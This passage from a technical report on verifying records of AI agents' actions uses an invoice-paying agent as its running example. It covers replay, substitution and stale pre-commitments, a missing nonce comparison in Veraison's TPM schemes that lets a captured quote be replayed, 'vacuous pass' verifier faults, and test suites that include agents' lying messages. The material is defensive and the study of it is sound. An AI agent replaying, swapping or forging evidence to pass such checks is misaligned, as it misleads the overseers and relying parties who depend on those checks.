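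He and Yu distinguish a lost reply from a new attempt. Each proposal has an identifier tied to one final outcome. If the outcome never reached the proposer, the proposer looks it up under the old identifier. If the kernel deferred or quarantined the proposal, a new attempt needs a new identifier that links to the old one. Under this rule, the invoice agent would start a new attempt, with a new identifier, only if the payment had not gone out.

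Even a reliable counter does not show why the first attempt stopped, since a power failure and an operator who cuts the power leave the same last entry. The other cases have the same limit. For example, either a faulty script or a fraudster can file the wrong record. Alshammari and colleagues likewise state that their verifier's findings do not establish intent or identify who was responsible.

### Missing evidence and inconclusive results

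If a source of evidence is unavailable, cases that the table separates can become identical.

| What the verifier lacks | Cases that then look alike |
| --- | --- |
| List of used pre-commitments | Genuine run and restart |
| Archive of change notices | Undeclared and declared change |
| Run record | Genuine run, stale pre-commitment, and both kinds of change |

"Inconclusive" is the right verdict in each row, because any other would be a guess. An automatic gate handles it like a rejection and does not release the payment. Msebenzi similarly requires programs to signal failure for both UNVERIFIABLE and INVALID.

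Alshammari and colleagues provide an example of what such guesses would cost. Their verifier first checks the signature and the digests, then whether the required records are present and fit together. Only after that does it apply rules about the agents' behaviour. It returns one of four outcomes:

- consistent, if every required check finished without finding a fault
- anomaly indicated, if the evidence supports at least one fault
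- inconclusive, if the evidence is intact but insufficient or ambiguous
- trace rejected, if the signature, a digest or the structure is wrong.

They ran 240 agent sessions. In half of them, they created one of six faults, such as an agent fetching a web address that the policy forbids. The other half were matching sessions without the fault. They then examined all 240 with three versions of the verifier:

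| What the verifier used | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Signature and digests only | All 240 intact, with no finding about behaviour |
| Records, but not the links between them | All 240 inconclusive |
| Records and links | 120 with an anomaly, 120 consistent |

The full version was right every time and identified the faulty record in all 120 cases. The version without links would have passed 120 faulty sessions if it had treated untested sessions as consistent, or rejected 120 sound ones if it had rejected every untested session.

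The 240 results were inconclusive because the verifier was set to require the links. They do not show that the records alone were insufficient, and Alshammari and colleagues note that another verifier could work out the links from the records. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the language model chose the same action in all 20 repetitions of each situation. The experiment therefore covers about twelve situations rather than 240.

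In this system, some missing evidence leads to the same outcome as a forged signature. If the list of links is absent from the file altogether, the verifier rejects the trace, so an investigator who sees only the outcome cannot tell an incomplete export from an attack.

Krausz's October revision divides inconclusive results further. It has four states: `verified`, `contradicted`, `indeterminate` and `not_evaluated`. An `indeterminate` result must have one of three reasons: `divergence` if the sources conflict and the verifier cannot tell which is at fault, `absence` if the check produced no signal, or `instrument_failure` if the verifier's own equipment failed.

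A case in the draft shows why the cause matters. Over nineteen days, two parties sent requests to the same address on the same server. The one that sent requests at a high rate counted 3,008 refusals with the status code for "too many requests", while the one that asked once a day recorded none. The first party caused the refusals itself, but a careless report could have counted them as server faults. Krausz therefore requires anyone who publishes a count of negative results to list the status codes behind it. Similarly, an invoice verifier that queries a log too often might report missing records for operators who had registered everything.

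An operator with a bad record may withhold it, preferring "inconclusive" to "rejected". In He and Yu's design, the proposer does not have this choice, because a trusted service collects the evidence and returns an authenticated "missing" for anything it cannot get. For run 42, the verifier could ask the operator, the log and the witness for the record, and note who failed to deliver it. If the record has not arrived by a deadline, the relying party may then refuse payment under rules it announced in advance. The verdict on the evidence should still be "inconclusive", because the verifier has not seen the record.

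### Existing vocabularies

The table shows how several published vocabularies would label a replay and a swapped record. AR4SI, short for Attestation Results for Secure Interactions, is an IETF draft that defines grades for how trustworthy a device or program is. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, by Anton Sokolov, applies these grades to records of agents' actions and adds a two-part verdict. One part states whether someone authorised the action, and the other gives the state of the platform that recorded it.

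| Vocabulary | Main answers | Genuine evidence presented again | Swapped record or outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Msebenzi | VALID, INVALID, UNVERIFIABLE | VALID | UNVERIFIABLE for one spliced entry, VALID for a whole chain |
| Alshammari and colleagues | Consistent, anomaly indicated, inconclusive, trace rejected | Undetected without an outside record | Trace rejected if someone changes the file after signing |
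| AR4SI, as Sokolov applies it | None, affirming, warning, contraindicated | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |
| Sokolov, platform part | Attested, contested, expired | Expired | Contested |
| *Actions with Receipts* | Valid or invalid, with reason codes | No test for earlier use | Invalid |

Msebenzi's VALID result for a whole chain from another run is consistent with the draft, which leaves freshness to the surrounding protocol. Alshammari and colleagues also rely on outside information for this case. They recommend comparing the signed receipt with an independent record of the expected incident and digest, because the time of issue does not show that the file is the right one.

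AR4SI gives a swapped outcome, an altered signature and a replay the same overall grade, so a relying party can tell them apart only by reading the details below it. Each property of the platform, such as its executable software, also gets a score. Scores from 32 to 95 count as warnings, and scores from 96 to 127 as contraindicated. In Sokolov's tests, the software score was 33 for the swapped outcome and 99 for the altered signature. For the replay, a separate rule assigned the overall grade without changing the software score.

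Sokolov's platform part comes closest to separating replay from substitution, because it marks a replay as "expired" and a swapped outcome as "contested". However, "expired" would also apply to the pre-commitment that waited in a queue, and "contested" also covers changed software. The authorisation part, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, does not resolve this, because a person may have properly authorised both runs whose evidence somebody mixed up.

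*Actions with Receipts* offers more detail, with reason codes that distinguish errors in the format, the source, the quotation and the sequence of events, among others. In one test, valid receipts were moved from one run to another, and the verifier detected 127 of 128 swaps. A simpler system with separate citations and logs detected 81, and adding a shared run number raised this to 121. The codes identify only which comparison failed, so a developer would still have to combine them to recognise a substitution.

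None of these five vocabularies has separate main answers for a stale pre-commitment, a replay and a substitution. None is an adopted standard, and other standards may draw the distinctions differently. For now, a developer can use one of the five vocabularies for the overall verdict and add reason codes to distinguish the three cases. The codes need published definitions, because the same words have different meanings elsewhere. In *Actions with Receipts*, for example, "replay" means checking a saved file again, and "stale" describes an outdated version of a document.

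### What the relying party does with each verdict

Separate verdicts are useful because they call for different responses, and the wrong one can do harm.

| Finding | Suitable response | Harmful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale pre-commitment | Sign again if the run has not started. Otherwise, check what changed during the delay | Accusing the operator of fraud over a slow queue |
| Replay | Investigate how the copy came into use, and review both payments | Signing a new pre-commitment without an investigation |
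| Substitution | Recover the true record from the operator, the log or a witness | Running the agent again, which may pay the invoice twice |
| Undeclared change | Stop the agent and identify the changed component, then re-approve or restore it | Approving the new configuration before anyone has examined it |
| Declared change | Check the approval and judge each part of the run separately | Rejecting an honest repair |
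| Restart | Ask the payment provider whether the money went out | Starting another attempt at once |
| Missing evidence | Obtain it, or repair the verifier | Treating the gap as a pass or as an attack |

If staff see only "rejected", they will probably handle every case the same way. The obvious choice is to sign again and repeat the run, because that fixes the most harmless problem. After a substitution, doing this would hide the failed check and might send a second payment.

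Reason codes also direct attention to the right cases. Suppose the verifier flags 100 runs in a month, of which 90 had stale pre-commitments, 8 were restarts and 2 had substituted records. An investigator has time for ten. If the runs all have the same label and the investigator picks at random, the chance of finding at least one substitution is

`1 − (90/100) × (89/99) ≈ 19%`

With codes, the investigator can start with both.

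### Overconfident labels

The names of the findings can imply more than the tests establish. "Replay" sounds like an attack, and Nelson's category "malicious substitution" covers even an operator correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt. A manager who reads such a label may suspend an operator before anyone has looked at the evidence.

This is a reason to word the verdicts carefully rather than merge them into one. The procedure's codes, such as `used_by_other_run`, describe a comparison without explaining its result. Krausz also requires a verifier to state what it observed whenever the cause could lie in either the evidence or the verifier itself. For the replay in run 42, a report could state that run 41 had used the pre-commitment at 14:00 and that the 14:04 challenge was missing, both of which an investigator can check.

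### Coarse public verdicts with restricted reasons

Detailed codes can also help an attacker by showing which test to work on next. They add little when the attacker can find a limit by trial. Someone who controls the scheduler can hold honest jobs for 5, 10 and 15 minutes and see which ones the verifier accepts, which reveals the age limit even if the only answers are "accepted" and "rejected". Codes reveal more when several tests fail at once, because they list everything the attacker has to fix. They can also disclose business information, such as the existence of run 41 or a recent change of policy.

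A verifier can publish only "accepted", "rejected" or "inconclusive" and give the codes that explain the verdict only to those who must act on them. This is better than withholding the codes from everybody, because the relying party needs the information in them. Msebenzi's draft permits a similar division, in which a program may report finer results if each belongs to exactly one of the three verdicts and the mapping is public.

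The verifier can commit to its reasons without revealing them:

```
public verdict
    run        42
    evidence   hashes of the statements examined
    rules      version of the verifier's policy
    verdict    rejected
    details    SHA-256(random value || full report)
    time       14:20
```

The verifier signs this statement and gives the full report and the random value to the relying party and the auditor. They can check that the report matches the hash, so the verifier cannot change its reasons later. The random value must be long and secret because the possible reports are few enough to guess. The run number and the evidence hashes prevent anyone from reusing the verdict for another run.

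Deciding how much to tell the operator is difficult because an honest operator needs the reasons to repair a fault or contest a rejection, but a dishonest one could use them, along with the signing key it holds, to prepare a more convincing file. One solution is to give the operator the full report only after the auditor has obtained copies from the logs, witnesses and payment provider. Before a run starts, a short instruction such as "request a new challenge and sign again" is often enough.

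A signed verdict is itself evidence that someone may question. He and Yu distinguish four levels of support for the receipts their kernel issues. At the first level, the receipt is well formed and has a valid signature. At the second, the signature comes from a trusted key and covers the result and the reason. At the third, someone can repeat the decision from the stored inputs and the same version of the rules. At the fourth, a log or certified snapshot shows that the result took effect. This matters because a kernel may sign a receipt for a change that then fails to save. To let an auditor repeat the judgement on run 42, the verifier has to keep the statements, its challenge, the relevant entries from the list of used pre-commitments, and the version of its rules.

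## Verifiers that accepted bad evidence, and how to test for such faults

The decision procedure for run 42 gives the right verdict only if the program makes every listed comparison. A missing comparison is easy to overlook because honest evidence still passes and forged signatures still fail. Anton Sokolov's *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* reports such an omission in Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of a remote attestation verifier.

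### How a TPM quote covers an outcome

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and keeps measurements of a computer, usually hashes of the software it loads. The measurements go into Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement:

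`new value = SHA-256(old value || measurement)`

The result depends on every measurement since the last reset, and on their order.

A quote is the TPM's signed statement about selected registers. The TPM hashes their values together, adds bytes supplied by the requester, and signs both with an attestation key that stays inside the chip. The added bytes, called qualifying data, normally contain the verifier's challenge.

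Output-binding protects the account of what an agent did. Before requesting the quote, the agent's software hashes the outcome and extends a register with the hash. If someone later swaps the outcome, the new outcome's hash will not reproduce the signed register value.

Suppose the invoice agent's register starts at zero, and the software extends it with the outcome hashes m41 and m42 of the two runs. After run 42 it contains

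`SHA-256(SHA-256(0 || m41) || m42)`

If somebody submits run 41's outcome as run 42's, the verifier computes a value that differs from the register's. The verifier also needs run 41's measurement, m41, for this computation, because the register doesn't store the measurements separately. The TPM signs whatever the software measures, so a compromised agent can still extend the register with the hash of a false outcome.

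### Sokolov's test cases

Sokolov ran the experiments on one workstation, with a TPM emulated in software:

1. The emulated TPM created an attestation key.
2. A script extended four registers. Three received hashes of labels that stood in for the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel, and the fourth received the hash of the outcome of an agent's tool call.
3. The script gave Veraison the public key and a reference value, which is the expected hash of the four registers.
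4. Veraison opened a session and sent a 32-byte nonce.
5. The TPM signed a quote over the four registers, with the nonce as qualifying data.
6. Veraison appraised the quote and returned a signed result.

Veraison leaves the appraisal to plug-ins called schemes, one for each kind of evidence. Sokolov used the scheme `tpm-enacttrust` and tried three cases.

| Case | What differed | Veraison's rating |
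| --- | --- | --- |
| Good run | Nothing | Affirming |
| Swapped outcome | The fourth register contained the hash of another outcome | Contraindicated |
| Damaged quote | One byte of the signed data | Contraindicated, with a note that the signature had failed |

In the swapped case, the TPM signed the changed register, so the signature was valid and only the comparison with the reference value could fail. But the reference value came from the good run, so Veraison had the right outcome in advance. A verifier for the invoice agent can't be given the outcome of run 42 beforehand, so it would have to compute the expected register value from the record it receives.

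Sokolov confirmed the good result with a separate program that checked the signature and compared the register hash with the reference value. Veraison's scheme makes the same two checks, so the separate program would also have accepted a replay.

### The missing nonce comparison

Sokolov had earlier written a small verifier that recognised replays, and noticed that Veraison had no result for them. Its `tpm-enacttrust` scheme never compared the nonce in the quote with the nonce of the session. As long as the key and the reference value stayed the same, anyone who had captured one good quote could present it again in a later session and get the rating "affirming", even if an attacker had taken over the machine in the meantime.

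Veraison's output made this harder to notice, because Veraison copies the session's nonce into a field called `eat_nonce` in each result. That field shows only which session produced the result, but a reader who finds the right nonce there may assume that the quote contained it.

The fix has two parts. One new line in the scheme passes on the nonce from the quote, and a policy then compares it with the session's:

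```
scheme:   claims.nonce = qualifying data from the quote

policy:   expected = session nonce, in the same encoding
          if claims.nonce = expected:   keep the scheme's rating
          otherwise:                    contraindicated
```

The encoding matters because the two nonces arrive in different forms of base64, a way to write bytes as text. One form uses `+` and `/` where the other uses `-` and `_`. Without a conversion, the policy would reject every honest quote whose nonce contains one of these characters. A 32-byte nonce has 42 characters that can take any of the 64 values, so the probability is

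`1 − (62/64)^42 ≈ 74%`

A developer who tried one honest quote would have a 26% chance of missing the fault.

With both parts in place, Sokolov submitted the same quote twice. Veraison rated it "affirming" in the quote's original session and "contraindicated" in a new one.

### What Sokolov ran and what the source code shows

Both results come from the corrected build. The result files Sokolov lists do not include a replay on the original build. The claim that the original accepts a replay rests on its source code, which doesn't mention the nonce or the qualifying data anywhere in the scheme. This is strong evidence, since a copied quote passes both checks the scheme makes, but a recorded run would be better.

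Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes without running them.

| Scheme | Compares the nonces | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `tpm-enacttrust` | No | Source code, and runs of the corrected build |
| `parsec-tpm` | No | Source code |
| `psa-iot` | Yes | Source code |
| `arm-cca` | Yes | Source code |
| `sevsnp` | Yes | Source code |

The omission therefore affects both schemes for TPMs and none of the three for other platforms. Veraison's shared framework creates the nonce but leaves each scheme to compare it with the nonce in the evidence, so anyone writing a new scheme has to remember to add that check. A shared test that submits the same evidence to two sessions would find the omission in any scheme.

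Sokolov reported the fault to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a Veraison contributor proposed a code change, and a maintainer approved it. The change passes on the nonce and adds tests for replay, including the two forms of base64, but it does not include the policy that makes the comparison. Sokolov reports the approval but no merge or release, so an installed copy may still accept replays. An operator can test for this by submitting the same quote to two sessions. After an update, the operator has to rebuild Veraison from scratch, because an ordinary rebuild can reuse the old compiled scheme.

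The study has one author and covers one verifier. Someone who controls the computer can probably read an emulated TPM's keys, so the output-binding tests don't demonstrate the protection a hardware chip would give. Sokolov planned a run with a hardware TPM for July 2026 but reports no result. The missing comparison doesn't depend on the kind of TPM, because the scheme processes quotes from both kinds in the same way.

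### Checks with nothing to check

An older fault, in the tool cosign, also let evidence with valid signatures pass verification despite a missing check. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2022-35929. Developers use cosign to sign software and to verify signed statements about it, called attestations. A user can ask for an attestation of a particular type. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026), cosign could report that verification had succeeded when at least one attestation had a valid signature but none had the requested type.

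An invoice verifier would have a similar fault if it reported success on a file that contained a validly signed pre-commitment but no run record. The rule "every run record in the file has a valid signature" holds for a file with no run records, so the verifier must first check that the file contains at least one.

Hill uses the term "vacuous pass" for an acceptance in which the intended comparison never took place. The study concerns Hill's own verifier, which checks bundles of evaluation results before they enter a public registry. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, showed that it accepted a bundle with false headline numbers. The supporting file was empty, so the verifier recomputed nothing and found no contradiction. Hill adopted D'Erme's correction and then found four more faults of the same kind:

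- The verifier skipped a comparison if a number was stored as text.
- It made only the checks that the bundle listed, so a bundle could leave one out.
- It counted an unknown severity label as zero instead of reporting an error.
- It compared some fields only if they were present, so removing a field removed the comparison.

In each case, the party that supplied the evidence could decide whether the check happened. The invoice verifier would have the last fault if it compared configuration digests only when the record contained one, so it should treat a missing digest as a failure. Hill's specification explicitly allowed the behaviour behind the first and third faults.

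### Disabling rejections one at a time

Hill wanted to know how much of the verifier's rejection code the tests exercised. Mutation testing measures this by making a small deliberate change to a program and running its tests. If every test still passes, the tests do not cover that change.

Hill applied this to the verifier's 112 refusal sites, the statements that add a reason for rejection to its list of failures. Hill disabled each in turn and ran the unit tests, a check that the verifier still accepted a valid bundle, and a check that it still rejected 16 tampered ones. At least one of these detected the change in 37 cases. In the other 75, everything still passed, so a developer could have accidentally deleted any one of those rejections without a warning. The largest group among those 75, with 26 sites, compared declared totals with totals recomputed from the evidence.

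The 16 tampered bundles, which were included to show that the verifier could reject a bundle, exposed only 10 of the 112 changes when used alone. Disabling a refusal site lets a bundle through only if no other site rejects it, so each bundle can expose at most one change, and all 16 together can expose at most 16.

| Version of the verifier and its tests | Refusal sites scored | Changes noticed | Share |
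| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Hill corrected the four faults | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After the corrections, with a new tampered bundle for each | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After 75 more tests | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| A later version | 143 | 143 | 100% |

Correcting the four faults hardly changed the score. The corrections added seven refusal sites, and the tests covered two of them. The tests still covered 37 of the original 112 sites. The score rose only when Hill wrote a test for each of the other 75. Much of that rise follows from the method, since a test written for one refusal site will fail when someone disables that site.

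The first measurement after the corrections gave an incorrect perfect score of 119 out of 119. Two unit tests were already failing before Hill disabled anything, so the script counted every change as detected. The script now stops unless all tests pass on the unchanged program.

The later score of 100% does not show that the verifier is correct either. D'Erme found that this version accepts a bundle in which an evidence file is only a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. No statement rejects such links, so the method had nothing to disable. It would also have missed Veraison's fault, because `tpm-enacttrust` contained no nonce comparison to disable, and one of Hill's four faults, the one in which a bundle left out a check.

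Disabling all 143 sites one at a time took less than six minutes, so a developer can repeat the measurement after every change. The evidence that it is useful comes from a single program, whose author also designed the measurement.

### Bad cases that only one test can catch

To find comparisons missing from a verifier's code, a tester needs bad evidence derived from the rules rather than from the code. A good test case changes one fact and leaves the evidence otherwise valid. Suppose a tester changes the run number in run 42's record to 41 but keeps the original signatures. The verifier rejects the record because the signatures fail. A verifier that never compares run numbers would also reject it, so the case doesn't test that comparison. The 17 damaged bundles in Alshammari and Bahsi's study had the same limitation.

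The tester therefore has to rebuild every hash and signature that depends on the change. Zhu and Wang (2026) used altered records of this kind in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. They designed rules for how permissions pass from an agent to its modified successors, then ran 32 decisions through each of two kinds of software connection, producing 64 traces. A separate checker accepted all 64. It also rejected all 28 altered traces that had a rebuilt outer seal, so it could not have relied on a broken seal to detect those alterations. This sample is small. If the alterations were independent, a checker that missed one in ten would still reject all 28 about 5% of the time.

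Zhu and Wang's prototype protects its records with hashes but has no public-key signatures. For signed evidence, the tester also needs a signing key. No production verifier must trust that key, because a false record with correct hashes and a trusted signature is a working forgery, even if it was made for a test.

For the invoice agent, the main cases could look like this:

| One change to run 42 | What the tester rebuilds | Expected code |
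| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit of the pre-commitment's signature | Nothing | `altered_or_forged` |
| Another challenge in the pre-commitment | Pre-commitment's signature and the whole record | `wrong_precommitment` |
| Signing time of 13:53 | Pre-commitment's signature and the whole record | `too_old` |
| Run number 41 in every entry | Links and signatures in the record | `record_of_other_run` |
| Another pre-commitment's hash in every entry | Links and signatures in the record | `record_broken` |
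| Digest of B as the observed configuration | Links and signatures in the record | `undeclared_change` |
| No closing entry | Nothing | `record_incomplete` |
| Verifier's list shows that run 41 used the pre-commitment | Nothing | `used_by_other_run` |
| Verifier's list shows an earlier start by run 42 | Nothing | `repeated_start` |

Changing the pre-commitment takes the most work because it changes the hash `c`. The tester puts the new `c` into every entry, recomputes the links from the first entry to the last, and signs everything again. In the case with the 13:53 signing time, the verifier's file must also show that the verifier sent the challenge before 13:53. Otherwise, a verifier that compares those two times could reject the evidence for a different but equally valid reason.

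The last two cases change the verifier's stored list and leave the evidence unchanged. A real replay of run 41's pre-commitment also has the wrong challenge, so a verifier with a broken list would still reject it. The suite should include the complete attack too, with both codes expected, to test whether the verifier reports everything it finds.

### Checking the reason as well as the rejection

A test that checks only for a rejection can pass for the wrong reason. In one of Hill's early checks, all 16 tampered bundles seemed to fail, but the verifier had never started. The script had counted the operating system's error as a rejection.

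A later case was harder to spot. Downloading Hill's files on a Windows computer with common default settings changed their line endings and therefore their hashes. The verifier still rejected all 20 tampered bundles then in the collection, but for 14 of them it gave the changed hashes as the reason instead of the intended one. It also rejected the valid bundle, which exposed the problem.

Each test should therefore compare the full list of reason codes with the expected one. The tester can then disable the intended comparison and run the case again. If the verifier now accepts the evidence, no other check would have rejected it. Hill did this for most of the 75 new tests, and rewrote several that had relied on an outdated hash instead of the intended comparison.

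### Conformance vectors

A conformance vector is a fixed input with its expected result, which different programs can use to check that they follow the same specification. *PCM*, the protocol for messages between agents, has 187 vectors. The expected verdict is "accept" for 30, "reject" for 110 and "accept-unproven" for 46. "Accept-unproven" means that nothing failed but something depends on the sender's word. The last vector contains a number too large for the format, and the program must refuse to read it.

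A program passes a vector if it returns the right verdict and the right separate results for the signature, replay, message format, permissions and each claim. Its written explanations do not count. These results show a developer which part of the verifier is wrong, but not always which comparison, because a claim gets the result "failed" whether its record has a bad hash or comes from another run. A suite for the invoice verifier can be more precise by including the reason codes in the expected result.

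Some of the vectors contain honest messages that a careless verifier would reject. In one, two agents have the same name but belong to different logs. A verifier that records used nonces by agent name alone would mix them up and could mistake an honest message for a replay.

*PCM* also has a larger benchmark of 926 messages from real runs of its software, of which 712 contain a lie. The labels are based on what happened in each run, not on any verifier's output. The lies include 42 that cite records of another run, 55 that use evidence from another log or another customer's area, and 50 replays. The protocol's verifier accepted none of these.

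The replays come in five kinds, with ten messages each:

- a message with a nonce that the receiver has already seen
- a message addressed to another receiver
- a message that is too old
- a message presented again after the receiver has restarted
- an old message whose nonce the receiver has dropped from a full list.

The benchmark's model of an existing web standard, which used a time limit and kept a list of nonces in memory, caught the first three kinds and missed the last two. It would have passed every test in a suite that only repeated messages immediately.

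Two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages. In an earlier version of the benchmark, they had disagreed on five, all because of the number `1e400`, which one parsed as infinity and the other rejected. That version also revealed a fault they shared. The protocol let a receiver accept a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request, so the designers changed the rules.

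### Honest controls

A verifier that rejects everything gets a perfect score on bad evidence, so a test suite also needs honest cases. The table shows the results for the honest messages and the lies in the *PCM* benchmark.

| | Accept | Accept-unproven | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 83 honest messages | 69 | 12 | 2 |
| 712 lies | 10 | 76 | 626 |

The false-rejection rate is 2 out of 83, or 2.4%. In both cases the agent had contacted a web server, as it claimed, but the server returned "not found" and the software recorded the call as failed. The 12 honest messages in the middle column used a weaker form of the claim about a person's approval than the request required.

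In all ten accepted lies, the sender cited a real event whose result no longer held. In five, software tests passed and then failed after a code change, and the sender cited the pass. In the other five, the sender cited a file that someone had since overwritten. The records were genuine and came from the right run. The protocol's claims cover only whether an event happened, so a receiver that needs to know the present state has to check it separately.

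The most useful honest controls lie close to a limit or resemble an attack. For the invoice verifier, they would include:

- a pre-commitment signed exactly 11 minutes before the start, the oldest that the age test allows
- two honest runs that pay the same amount to the same supplier
- a change of configuration with a valid notice
- challenges that contain each of the characters that differ between the two forms of base64.

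The number of controls limits what a good result can show. If a verifier accepts 100 out of 100 honest cases, its true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only if the cases resemble the evidence operators actually send, and cases chosen for their difficulty do not.

### Finding merged verdicts with a confusion matrix

The table of honest messages and lies is a small confusion matrix, with rows for what each case really is and columns for what the verifier returned. Giving each kind of case its own row also shows which kinds the verifier cannot tell apart.

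Suppose a developer writes a verifier that tests the signature, age, single use, record link and configuration. It doesn't compare the challenge, its list of used pre-commitments doesn't say which run used them, and it ignores change notices. The tester prepares ten versions of each of the seven cases, with different amounts and times. In this invented example, the verifier returns:

| Actual case | Accepted | Too old | Already used | Other run's record | Configuration differs |
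| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine run | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale pre-commitment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Undeclared change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Declared change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Restart | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the tester counted only rejected attacks, the verifier would score 40 out of 40. But the matrix shows that two of its verdicts, "already used" and "configuration differs", each cover both a harmful kind of case and an innocent one.

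A single number can summarise how much the verdicts reveal. Someone who sees only the verdict does best by guessing the most common case in that column. The share of correct guesses is

`sum of the largest count in each column / number of cases`

Here it is 50 out of 70 (71%). The naive verifier, which accepts everything, reaches 10 out of 70 (14%), and the full decision procedure reaches 100%.

The number depends on the mix of cases, and in practice attacks are much rarer than accidents, so the tester should also read the matrix column by column.

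The matrix needs an extra column for cases where the verifier crashes or returns nothing, so that nobody counts these as rejections. It reveals only the faults that its rows can trigger. The seven rows above do not expose the missing challenge comparison, because the list of used pre-commitments catches the replay anyway. To expose it, the matrix needs an eighth row in which someone starts run 42 with a recent, unused pre-commitment that the operator signed for run 43. The list shows no earlier use, the age is within the limit, and the record contains the right run number and the hash of the pre-commitment presented. The developer's verifier accepts all ten versions.
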